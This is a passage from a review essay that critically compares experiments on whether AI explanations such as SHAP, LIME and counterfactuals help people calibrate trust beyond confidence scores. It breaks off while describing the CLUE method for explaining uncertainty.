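The earlier SHAP example divided up a prediction in percentage points. For many classifiers, software computes the contributions in *log-odds* instead. A probability $p$ has log-odds of $x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$ converts back. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, positive values mean more than 50%, and negative values mean less. A model that gives the average person a 25% chance of a high income therefore starts at −1.1. Here are its contributions for two people:

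| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Married | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Occupation | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Education | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Total | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Chance of a high income | 52% | 89% |

The model predicts a high income for both people, and marriage is the longest bar in both charts. A user who checks whether the main reason makes sense will find the same sensible reason in both, even though the first prediction is barely better than a coin toss. In the first chart, the shorter bars nearly cancel out the effect of marriage, while in the second they add to it. Researchers had hoped that no attribute would stand out when a model was unsure, but one can stand out even when the others nearly cancel its effect.

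The user has to add up the bars by eye to recover the confidence, and Zhang and colleagues' chart had nine bars. The user must then convert the total into a probability, and the conversion isn't proportional. Increasing the total from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, but increasing it from 2 to 4 raises the probability only to 98%.

Zhang and colleagues reproduce two of their charts for low-confidence predictions, and in both, marital status is the main reason for predicting a high income. They suspect that participants looked at the top few bars and checked only whether those were sensible. They didn't test this, and they also mention that participants may have found the chart overwhelming or ignored it.

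A designer could solve the problem by printing the total as a percentage under the bars. But that percentage would be a confidence score, so users would be calibrating their trust with the score rather than the bars.

### What explanations add to a score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one and 50 book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. About 100 people completed each condition of each task.

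The researchers chose the questions so that the AI system would be about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people without the system's help scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. On the review tasks, participants earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the system.

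One group saw the system's recommendation and its confidence score. The others saw these plus one of three kinds of explanation:

- A *one-sided* explanation gave reasons for the recommended answer.
- A *two-sided* explanation also gave reasons for the runner-up.
- An *adaptive* explanation was one-sided when the system was confident and two-sided when it wasn't.

Since everyone who saw an explanation also saw the score, the comparison shows what explanations add to a score. For the reviews, the researchers used LIME to choose which words to highlight as the explanation. LIME estimates each word's influence by removing words and measuring how the prediction changes. No software could write good explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

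On the beer reviews in the main study, people alone got 82% right and the system got 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence score got 89%, and those who also saw one-sided explanations got 88%. On every task, all the groups with AI help did better than either people or the system alone, which is called complementary performance, and no kind of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score.

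This null result is more informative than Zhang and colleagues', which came from nine people. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, the beer results are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about one percentage point from one-sided explanations.

The averages combine two opposite effects. One-sided explanations made people more accurate when the system was right but, on the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong, which is what would happen if the explanations simply persuaded people to agree with the system. On the book reviews, however, people with one-sided explanations did about 5% better when the system was wrong than people with only the score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the system less on this task because most of its errors were easy to spot. In their written comments, 30% of participants on this task said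 they had mostly ignored the system, compared with 11% on the logic questions.

The researchers used adaptive explanations to try to keep the benefit without the harm. On the reviews, they set the threshold at the system's median confidence, about 89%. When confidence was below the threshold, users saw the case for both "positive" and "negative". The system was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold and on 18 of the 25 below it, so seven of its eight errors came with the two-sided explanation.

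On low-confidence cases, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with the system less often than people who saw one-sided explanations, but their final accuracy was no better than with the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues give two possible reasons. A user who doubts the recommendation still has to find the right answer, and adaptive explanations don't help with errors the system makes with high confidence.

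To test whether the software's explanations were just poor, the researchers replaced the highlights in the adaptive version with phrases that one of them had picked by hand. Accuracy didn't improve significantly. But on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score.

The participants' comments also suggest that few people used the explanations to check the system. In a sample of 409 comments, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check its reasoning. Another 29 described using them to read faster. Ninety people mentioned the confidence score, and 24 of these described using a cut-off. The researchers had named the system Marvin, and one of the 24 wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it."

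However, no group in the experiment saw the recommendation without the score, so the results don't show how much the score contributed. People may have reached 89% on the beer reviews by combining their own reading with the system's answer, with little help from the score. Zhang and colleagues did include a group without scores, and found that showing scores didn't improve accuracy. The two experiments are therefore stronger evidence that explanations add little than that scores help a lot.

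### Why an earlier experiment seemed to disagree

Before these studies, several experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues listed eight studies of AI explanations, including one by Zhang and colleagues, and found none in which people with AI help did better than the AI alone.

In one of these, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had written the fakes. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The model was a simple linear classifier that weighted the words in a review and was right 87% of the time.

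| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction, with the most influential words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In the deception-detection experiment mentioned earlier, highlighting the words raised accuracy by more than 10 points over showing the prediction alone. But people could gain simply by accepting more of the model's answers, so the result is not clearly a success for explanations.

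Suppose someone takes the model's answer on a randomly chosen share of cases and gives their own on the rest. Raising that share by 30 percentage points would raise their accuracy by 11 points on Lai and Tan's task, where the model is 36 points more accurate than the person. It would add 3 points on Zhang and colleagues' task and less than 1 on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews. An aid that only persuades people to accept the model's answers more often will therefore look very useful in the first experiment and nearly useless in the third.

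Lai and Tan's own figures fit this account. With the highlighted words, people's answers matched the model's on 78.7% of reviews. If they had chosen those reviews at random, they would have been right when they followed a correct prediction or rejected an incorrect one:

$$0.787\times 0.87+0.213\times 0.13\approx 0.712$$

That is 71.2%, and they actually scored 72.5%, so telling right predictions from wrong ones added only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from Lai and Tan's charts, which show that people accepted both right and wrong predictions more often when they had explanations.

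In another condition, Lai and Tan highlighted words at random. People still followed the model significantly more often than when they saw the prediction alone, with a match rate of 73.4%. Genuine highlights raised the rate further, so participants got something from their content, but much of the effect came from having any highlights at all.

Numbers had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told some participants, falsely, that the model was only about 50% accurate. These people still followed it more than people who received no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". The figure described overall accuracy, not confidence in each case, and Zhang and colleagues chose their wording with this result in mind. Still, a badly worded number can persuade people to follow a model without calibrating their trust, just as an explanation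 can.

### Confidence levels against other aids

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared confidence levels with five other aids. They showed 108 people pairs of meals and asked which would be better for keeping the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes stable. Participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and after seeing one of the aids. With 18 people for each aid, the six were:

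- a written explanation
- a visual explanation, which labelled the foods in the pictures
- confidence levels
- a request for participants to rate their own confidence and the AI's
- questions from the AI to make them reflect
- a chart of their own and the AI's past performance

Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw confidence levels (p = 0.004), and the researchers also report that these participants became better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Their self-reported trust didn't rise and if anything fell slightly, from 5.2 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, so people can get better at judging when to rely on an AI without trusting it more.

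This gain in accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues didn't find, may not have come from showing the AI's confidence alone. The display also showed an estimate of the participant's own chance of choosing correctly, which the researchers obtained from the language model GPT-4o. The prompt for this estimate included the participant's past choices and the correct answer to the current question, so a low estimate could have hinted that the participant's instinct was wrong. A real system couldn't give that hint because it wouldn't know the correct answer.

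The study is also weak evidence about how explanations compare. Its results section reports a significant gain in accuracy from visual explanations (p = 0.018), but its abstract and discussion attribute the gain to written explanations and describe the visual ones as ineffective. The accuracy tests compare each group with itself over the course of the task, so a significant result for one aid and not for another doesn't show that the first is better.

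Across all six groups, participants began with the right answer in 203 of the cases where the AI chose the wrong meal. They abandoned it in 94 of these after seeing the AI's choice, before any aid appeared. So a recommendation can mislead people even without an explanation to support it.

### How far explanations persuade

Recent experiments with language models have mostly found that explanations don't help users tell right advice from wrong. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, written explanations increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers warn against reading the increase in following right advice as better judgement, because explanations' effect on how often people followed advice didn't differ significantly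 between right and wrong advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives stronger evidence of persuasion. People who saw only the predictions judged them fairly well, relying more on the right ones than the wrong ones. When a language model added explanations, people relied on the predictions more, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Average accuracy didn't improve. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, and fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with them than with neutral explanations or none.

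Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence in their own answers rose significantly. They could have done far better by copying the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

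But explanations don't always persuade. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict either a person's income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw both the prediction and the rule behind it. Each rule listed a few facts about the person being judged that were enough to determine the model's prediction, regardless of that person's other attributes.

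The rules didn't significantly improve accuracy, but they also didn't make people follow the AI more. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the rules didn't change this. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the predictions they saw, and 10 of those 14 had seen no rules. With 50 people in each condition, this result is more reliable than that of Zhang and colleagues' chart experiment, and it agrees with it.

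The claim that explanations mostly persuade is therefore too strong as a general rule. Zhang and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign of persuasion, while Lai and Tan, Bansal and colleagues and the experiments with persuasive text did. The results more consistently support a weaker claim, that these explanations rarely helped people separate right answers from wrong ones. That is enough to justify showing only a score, because even an explanation that people ignore adds clutter.

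The evidence that people respond to confidence is also mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, while the kind of explanation they saw made no difference. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores barely affected trust. Trust depended much more on the accuracy the researchers stated for the model and the accuracy participants observed.

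### Whether other explanations would do better

A defender of explanations can reply that these experiments tested a narrow range of designs. Bars, highlighted words and short arguments for the recommended answer all present the case for the model's output, so it isn't surprising if they fail to expose its errors. Zhang and colleagues make this point themselves, citing research in which people judged a model's fairness. Explanations that showed only the few attributes whose change would flip the prediction alarmed people more than explanations that listed every attribute, and were therefore better at exposing an unfair model. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which comparisons with examples from other categories helped people discover an AI's limitations.

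Bansal and colleagues' results weaken this reply but don't refute it. They tested explanations that argued for both answers, explanations that adapted to the system's confidence, and explanations that a person had written or selected. None did better than the confidence score, but they didn't test explanations that give users something to check outside the system.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined how people used AI help to answer questions. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research by Kim and colleagues on language models, in which explanations increased reliance, whereas links to sources could help users reject more of the wrong answers. A user can open a source and find that it doesn't support the answer,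 but can't check the answer this way with a bar chart.

The 2024 vehicle-selection experiment also fits this reply. Seeing the software's calculations helped participants, but seeing its confidence didn't. Participants could compare the calculations with the mission's requirements, while those in the income experiment couldn't look up anyone's salary.

A user who has to open three sources for every answer may stop checking, and a score can show which answers are most worth checking. Checking only the half of Bansal and colleagues' reviews with the lowest confidence would have covered seven of the system's eight errors.

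The eighth error is harder to reconcile with the view that a score is enough, because the system made it with high confidence and the score gave users no reason to look twice. Tomsett and colleagues' scenario with the familiar camouflage pattern involves an error of this kind, since the model is confident and only its reasons reveal the problem. A well-calibrated model can still make such errors, and its calibration holds only for cases like those on which developers checked it. Users need other information to catch these errors, and an explanation could supply it if they know enough to recognise a bad reason.

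## The case that explanations and uncertainty do different jobs

Some people argue that a confidence score helps users decide when to rely on a system, while explanations help them understand it. A loan officer who relies on a score may still have to tell an applicant why they were rejected, and "the model was 85% sure" doesn't answer that. The officer may also want to know what the applicant could change, or how the model would treat a similar applicant. People who hold this view can accept most of the evidence for showing only a score, because an experiment that measures only accuracy doesn't test whether explanations help users understand the system.

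Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, argue that explanations and uncertainty serve different purposes, and they test this claim. They object that earlier experiments treated the two as rival signals of reliability, although the main purpose of an explanation is understanding. They also argue that neither can easily replace the other, because an uncertainty score doesn't show why the model got something wrong, and users can't easily work out the model's confidence from an explanation. They cite research suggesting that people facing high-stakes decisions may reject even an accurate model if it comes without explanations.

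Someone interested only in trust calibration could reply that understanding matters when it helps users catch errors, and that getting people to accept a bad model is no achievement. Papantonis and Belle's experiment is also relevant to this reply, because it tested both what people understood about the model and whether they could spot its mistakes.

### An experiment in four steps

Papantonis and Belle recruited 112 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (their abstract gives 120) and assigned them at random to four groups. Each group saw everything the previous one saw and something more:

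- The *prediction group* saw only the model's prediction.
- The *confidence group* also saw the model's confidence score.
- The *class-rate group* also saw how often the model correctly identified people with high incomes and people with low incomes.
- The *explanation group* also saw two SHAP charts, one local and one global.

The task was again to predict incomes from eight census attributes, but with the threshold raised to $100,000 to account for inflation. The model was 82% accurate overall and 75% accurate on the profiles chosen for the experiment. Fifteen other people had judged 65.6% of these profiles correctly without help.

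People tended to be sure of their own answer on only half of the profiles. Within each half, the model's confidence was above 80% for some profiles and below 65% for the others. Participants practised on 12 profiles with feedback and then judged 16 more, four from each combination of human and model confidence. For each profile, they answered alone, rated their confidence, saw the display and answered again. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the model, how well they understood its decision process and how much they trusted its prediction. At the end, they took a nine-question test about the model.

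### Where the model's help improved accuracy

Papantonis and Belle conclude that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy, but their results support this only weakly. With the model's help, the three groups that saw its confidence were significantly more accurate than the model itself, which scored 75%, and the prediction group wasn't. But two of those three, the class-rate and explanation groups, already scored above 75% alone, and the model's help didn't significantly improve their answers. The confidence group did improve significantly, but so did the prediction group, which gained the most. Comparing the groups' final accuracy with the model's therefore doesn't show that seeing its confidence helped, because a group could beat 75% by being good at the task already.

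The gains were concentrated in cases where the person was unsure and the model was confident. Someone who is right on 55% of such cases gains 30 points by adopting answers that are right 85% of the time, while someone already right on 80% gains only 5. In these cases, accuracy rose significantly in every group except the class-rate group, including the prediction group, whose members couldn't see that the model was confident. Unsure people tend to gain by switching to a good model's answer whether or not they see a score, so this result also doesn't show that the score guided them.

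When people were confident and the model wasn't, the display made almost no difference to accuracy. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly in most groups but rose slightly in the prediction group. The fall was significant only in the explanation group. Papantonis and Belle suggest that explaining a confident prediction made people rely on the model too much, though they also mention that the explanation group may have had too much information to keep track of.

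The first possibility would be a problem for the view that explanations and uncertainty do different jobs, because explanations would then also change reliance, and for the worse. But the evidence for it is thin. Each participant judged only four profiles of this type, and the drop is one of 16 comparisons (four groups in four kinds of case). Even if the displays had no effect, 16 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one significant result on average.

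### What the explanation group learned

The explanation group did much better on most of the final test. The comparisons below are with the prediction group.

| What the questions asked | Number of questions | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most and least to the model overall | 2 | Better |
| Which attribute mattered most for one particular person | 1 | Better (64.3% right, against none in any other group) |
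| Which changes to a profile would change the prediction | 2 | Better |
| What the model would predict for a new profile | 2 | Better |
| Whether a given prediction was right | 2 | No difference |

The other two groups did no better than the prediction group on any of these topics, so seeing the model's confidence did not measurably improve people's understanding of how it worked.

The questions about changes and new profiles are the most convincing part of this result. The explanation group had seen a chart of the attributes' overall importance on every trial, so they could answer the first two questions from memory. No chart showed what would change a prediction or what the model would predict for someone new, so they had to work that out from what they had seen of the model's predictions for other people.

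The most striking figure, 64.3% against none, comes from one question about one profile. If the question listed all eight attributes, random guessing would have produced about ten correct answers among the 84 or so people in the other groups. Since none of them got it right, the question probably had a tempting wrong answer, such as an attribute that matters a lot in general but didn't for this person. The result shows that local explanations can correct this kind of mistaken assumption, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much better people would do on other profiles.

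The groups also weren't fully comparable. Before the task, Papantonis and Belle gave the explanation group a three-question quiz on reading the charts and excluded anyone who got fewer than two right. The other groups had no such quiz. This may have left the explanation group with more attentive or more capable people, who would do better on any test. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 64.3% to none, but it could explain part of the smaller gaps.

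The last two questions asked whether a prediction was right, which is the one topic that matters directly for trust calibration. No group did better than any other, not even the better-informed one. Papantonis and Belle point out that everyone had practised this during the main task. A simpler explanation is that SHAP charts don't show whether the model's answers are right. Two questions per person are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

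People's ratings of how well they understood the model were a poor guide to these differences, and alone would not have shown most of what people learned from the explanations. The explanation group rated their understanding higher than the confidence and class-rate groups did, but not significantly higher than the prediction group, who had the least information. Papantonis and Belle think that people who saw only predictions assumed the model reasoned as they did, while those who saw its uncertainty were more cautious.

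### When the score stopped guiding reliance

If uncertainty guides reliance, people should say they relied on the model more when it was confident. In the confidence group, which saw only the scores, reliance ratings were 19% higher for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. In the class-rate and explanation groups, which saw the same scores alongside other information, the ratings hardly changed.

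Papantonis and Belle see the additional information as a correction, because people who knew how often the model failed on each class realised that a confident prediction could still be wrong, and those with explanations could judge each prediction by its reasons. People's choices do show that they used the class rates. When they were unsure and the model was confident, the class-rate group switched to the model's prediction in 89% of disagreements where it predicted less than $100,000, but in only 41% where it predicted more. The confidence group switched about equally often in both cases (60% and 57%).

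But the class rates may have misled people. Papantonis and Belle showed the model's *recall* for each class, the share of people in the class whom the model identifies correctly. They discuss it as if it were *precision*, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. The two can be very different. Recall was 91% for incomes below $100,000 and much lower for higher incomes. Suppose it was 55% for higher incomes, and take 100 people from each class, since the experiment used equal numbers of both.

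| | Model predicts less than $100,000 | Model predicts more than $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who earn less | 91 | 9 |
| 100 people who earn more | 45 | 55 |
| Share of these predictions that are right | 67% (91 of 136) | 86% (55 of 64) |

The model's predictions of high income are its more reliable ones, even though that class has the worse displayed rate, so anyone who avoided them because of the rate was making a mistake. The true rates in the experiment may have differed, because the researchers picked the profiles by hand, but two results fit this account. When people in the class-rate group changed their answer, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 67% in the confidence group. And when people in the explanation group switched to a prediction of high income, they were right 80% of the time. Papantonis and Belle take this as a sign that explanations helped people look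 past the poor class rate and check the model's reasoning. But if high-income predictions were right about that often anyway, people needed no extra insight to do this well.

The flat reliance ratings therefore have at least two possible causes. The additional information may have given people good reasons to discount the score, or it may have distracted or misled them. This experiment can't distinguish between these causes for the explanation group, which saw the class rates as well as the charts.

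### How trust and reliance come apart

In the explanation group, trust did follow the model's confidence (it was 12% higher for confident predictions) even though self-rated reliance didn't. Across all four groups, the two ratings responded to the same events quite differently:

| Change in the average rating | Reliance | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| When people were confident in their own answer | −13% | +7% |
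| When the model was confident | +5% | +5% |
| When people switched to the model's answer | +66% | +8% |

People who are sure of their answer have little need for the model, but they may trust its prediction more if it matches their own. People who switch to the model's answer rely on it heavily, perhaps because they have no better idea, but they don't trust it much more than usual.

This is a problem for experiments that measure trust by counting agreement or switching, as Zhang and colleagues did. In 29% of the trials where a participant and the model agreed, the participant rated their reliance below 3 out of 7, so agreement alone is weak evidence even of reliance. The 2023 preprint of *Why not both?* had already argued that people's self-confidence can distort any analysis based on agreement and switching. The comparison is limited because both columns of the table come from ratings,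 so "reliance" here means what people said they did.

Other studies that observed behaviour have found the same gap. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned nurses' shifts with AI advice welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them. Several said explanations made them trust the advice more and feel more ready to act on it. Yet explanations didn't significantly change how many suggestions people accepted, how confident they were in their decisions, or how they scored on a trust questionnaire.

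*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that displays with explanations, including one that let people ask questions in a chat, raised users' trust and their sense of understanding. The researchers' analysis suggests that these increases partly accounted for a rise in overreliance. People inclined to trust AI in general agreed with the system more and switched to its answers more often, but were worse at keeping their own right answers when its advice was wrong. If explanations are judged by understanding instead of accuracy, these results are a reason to test understanding with questions that have right answers, as Papantonis and Belle did.

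Real conversations with chatbots are harder to study because researchers can't ask users for a rating after every reply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a conversation log records what users write next but shows little of what they believe or later decide.

### The missing group

None of Papantonis and Belle's groups saw explanations without confidence scores, so it is impossible to tell whether the explanations would have worked as well alone, or whether the two kinds of information strengthened or weakened each other's effects. Bansal and colleagues also never showed explanations without confidence scores, and Mercado and colleagues never showed uncertainty alone.

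A full design has four groups, who see neither kind of information, only explanations, only confidence, or both. If $A$ is a group's average score on any measure, the *interaction* is

$$I=(A_{\text{both}}-A_{\text{confidence}})-(A_{\text{explanation}}-A_{\text{neither}})$$

The first bracket is what explanations add for people who have a score, and the second is what they add for people who don't. Here are three invented experiments with accuracy in per cent:

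| | Neither | Confidence only | Both | Explanation only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps separately | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 0 |
| Explanations make the score redundant | 65 | 70 | 75 | 75 | −5 |
| Explanations help only with a score | 65 | 70 | 75 | 65 | +5 |

A designer should show both the explanation and the uncertainty score in the first and third cases, but could drop the score in the second. Researchers who add information step by step see only the first three columns of numbers, which are identical in every row.

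If explanations and uncertainty do different jobs, an experiment that tests each alone, both together, and neither should find that confidence scores improve reliance with or without explanations. Explanations should likewise improve understanding with or without scores, and neither should weaken the other's effect.

In *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*, Schauer and Schnurr (2025) ran the full design online. Participants classified each loan applicant's credit score as poor, standard or good, using six facts such as income and outstanding debt. The study's registered plan called for 150 people in each group and an AI system that was right about 71% of the time. The explanations were SHAP charts. The certainty scores came from *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs a neural network many times with different parts switched off at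 random and measures how much its answers vary.

They found that only the combined display of explanations and uncertainty significantly improved accuracy and trust. They also reported positive spillover effects, and their plan included a phase in which people again worked without the AI. This is the best evidence so far for the 2020 proposal by Tomsett and colleagues, and it conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations add no benefit beyond a confidence score.

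Schauer and Schnurr call the effect synergistic, but the pattern they report doesn't establish an interaction. Suppose explanations alone raised accuracy by 2 points, scores alone by 3 and both together by 5, and that the experiment could detect only gains of 4 points or more. Only the combined display would be significant, even though each part contributed what it did alone. Interactions are also harder to detect. The registered plan was designed to find a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups. An interaction combines four groups' averages, so with the same number of people per group it would have to be about 0.35 standard deviations to be as likely to be detected. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, since showing both would be the right choice either way.

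Two earlier experiments with a similar design reached different results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the vehicle-selection study from 2024, 131 students made 200 choices each. Half the students saw labels saying whether the software was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). The researchers thought a low-confidence label might prompt people to study the fuller display more closely, so that the two would work better together, but they found no such effect on accuracy. With the "somewhat" label, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the effects roughly cancelled out. The fuller display improved accuracy to a similar extent with and without the labels. It led people to accept more right advice but didn't change how often they rejected wrong advice. However, the sparse display also contained some information about how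 the software weighed its criteria, so everyone in the experiment had at least a partial explanation.

Ling, Zhang and Du (2024), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found signs that showing a system's confidence can interfere with its explanations. Forty-two students worked on a simulated surveillance task while also doing a second task. The software detected objects and either gave no explanation, drew a box around what it had found, or added marked points to the box. Boxes with points improved performance only when the display didn't also show the software's confidence. Both kinds of explanation raised trust, but showing confidence didn't.

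So the three experiments found a benefit only from the combination, no interaction, and a benefit from explanations that disappeared when confidence was added. Schauer and Schnurr's is probably the largest and the closest to the loan officer's situation. Ling and colleagues' participants had two tasks competing for their attention, which would make any additional item on the screen more costly. None of this settles how the two kinds of information combine in general, and few other researchers have tried to find out. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, reviewed 92 papers on uncertainty in the data, the model, the explanation method and the user, and found that most examined one of these sources in isolation. (Schauer and Schnurr are among the review's authors.)

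### Different users and different explanations

Averages can hide opposite effects on different people, even in a full design. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, looked for such differences by reanalysing two experiments with 242 people in total. In one, which they had published as *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 146 people decided on loan applications. In the other, 96 people screened job candidates. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, with either a local feature-importance explanation or a "model-centric" one, such as a rule that the model follows.

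When the AI was right, its confidence mattered most. Cau and Spano's regression coefficients imply roughly these rates of right decisions:

| | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High AI confidence | 73% | 81% |

In the cases where the AI was right, local explanations helped by a similar amount at both levels of confidence. This suggests that explanations and confidence contribute separately, but an explanation that simply persuaded people to follow the AI more often would produce the same results, because following the AI was always the right decision in these cases.

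The cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence are more informative. In these cases, the effect of the explanation depended on people's *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored low, 28% copied the AI's wrong answer when they saw a model-centric explanation, compared with 11% when they saw a local one. Among those who scored high, the share rose from 17% with the model-centric explanation to about 24% with the local one. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details stopped the first group from copying blindly, while the second group thought harder about the explanation and persuaded themselves to accept it.

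The idea is plausible, but it rests on only 133 decisions divided between four kinds of case, and the statistical result is borderline (p = 0.041). The percentages also depend heavily on the task. Going by the regression table, people copied far more wrong answers when screening job candidates, where the rate fell from 81% to 62% in the first group and rose from 67% to 80% in the second. It would be premature to build a system that gives explanations only to people who dislike thinking hard.

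*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes another way explanations can change reliance. In this experiment, 126 people classified images. Seeing explanations alongside confidence scores made them better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong, but worse at switching to the AI's answer when it was right. These explanations seem to have made people more sceptical of all the advice, whereas the persuasive ones had the opposite effect. Together with Cau and Spano's results, this counts against the idea that reliance depends only on the score and not on the explanations.

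The kind of explanation also matters. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of counterfactual explanation, the *interval counterfactual*, on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. An ordinary counterfactual names one alternative, such as "the model would have predicted €50,000 less for a living area of 95 square metres and a garden of 40". An interval counterfactual gives ranges, such as 90 to 100 square metres for the living area and 35 to 45 for the garden. Each participant saw ordinary counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation.

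The experiment had three parts. In the first part, people saw the AI's prediction and the explanation and estimated the true price of 20 houses. Only the group with intervals came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations. In the second, people saw 20 houses without help and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than another on either estimate. In the third, people chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses, and the interval group chose the AI's significantly more often than the group without explanations.

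Röber and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations for both understanding and trust. The differences between the kinds of explanation weren't statistically significant, and the advantage of ordinary counterfactuals over no explanation was close to significant in the first part (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues count accurate price estimates as a sign of understanding the model, but explanations made no difference in their most direct test of understanding, which asked people to predict the model's output. Papantonis and Belle's explanation group did better on similar questions, although they only had to choose between two income classes, while Röber and colleagues' participants had to estimate a price.

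The third part measured reliance, which Röber and colleagues treat as demonstrated trust. Choosing the AI more often was mostly sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. In half of the trials, the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. With less information to judge for themselves, people in every group chose the AI most of the time, whether or not they had seen its reasons, and the advantage of intervals disappeared. The display never included the AI's confidence, and the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so people might have relied just as much on a worse model with equally neat intervals.

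## The case for explaining the uncertainty itself

Some researchers want systems to combine explanations with uncertainty by telling users why a prediction is uncertain. Their main argument is that the right response to a confidence score can depend on the reason for the uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts with 55% confidence that each of three loan applicants will repay. The first left the income field blank, so the loan officer can ask for a payslip. The second has a high income but a history of missed payments, so the officer has to weigh one against the other. The third runs a kind of business that was absent from the training data, so the officer should set the prediction aside. The ignorance score from evidential learning might identify the third applicant as unfamiliar, but it wouldn't show what was unfamiliar.

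Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, add a second argument. When a model is unsure, its prediction may depend on chance details of training, such as the random starting values of its parameters, and an explanation of that prediction will depend on them too. They therefore propose showing an ordinary feature-importance explanation when the model is confident and an explanation of the uncertainty when it isn't. Tomsett and colleagues instead propose giving users both kinds of information about the same output.

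Explaining the uncertainty, like showing a confidence score, does not warn users of a confident error such as the one with the familiar camouflage, because there is little uncertainty to explain.

### The smallest change that would make a model certain

Antorán and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), searches for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain about it. For example, if a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, CLUE might produce a similar digit with the top clearly closed and highlight the pixels that changed.

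The hard part is keeping the change realistic. A search that can alter any pixel may make the model certain by adding meaningless specks. With a table of personal data, it might tell rejected applicants that they would have got the loan at the age of −10. CLUE avoids this with a second neural network, a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses an input into a short code and turns codes back into inputs. Because this network learned from real data, the inputs it produces tend to be plausible. CLUE looks for the code $z$ that minimises

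$$L(z)=H\bigl(y\mid x(z)\bigr)+d\bigl(x(z),x_0\bigr)$$

where $x_0$ is the original input, $x(z)$ is the input produced from the code, $H$ is the model's uncertainty about that input, and $d$ is its distance from the original. The search works as follows:

1. The autoencoder turns the original input into a code.
2. It turns the code back into an input, and the model's uncertainty about this input is $H$.
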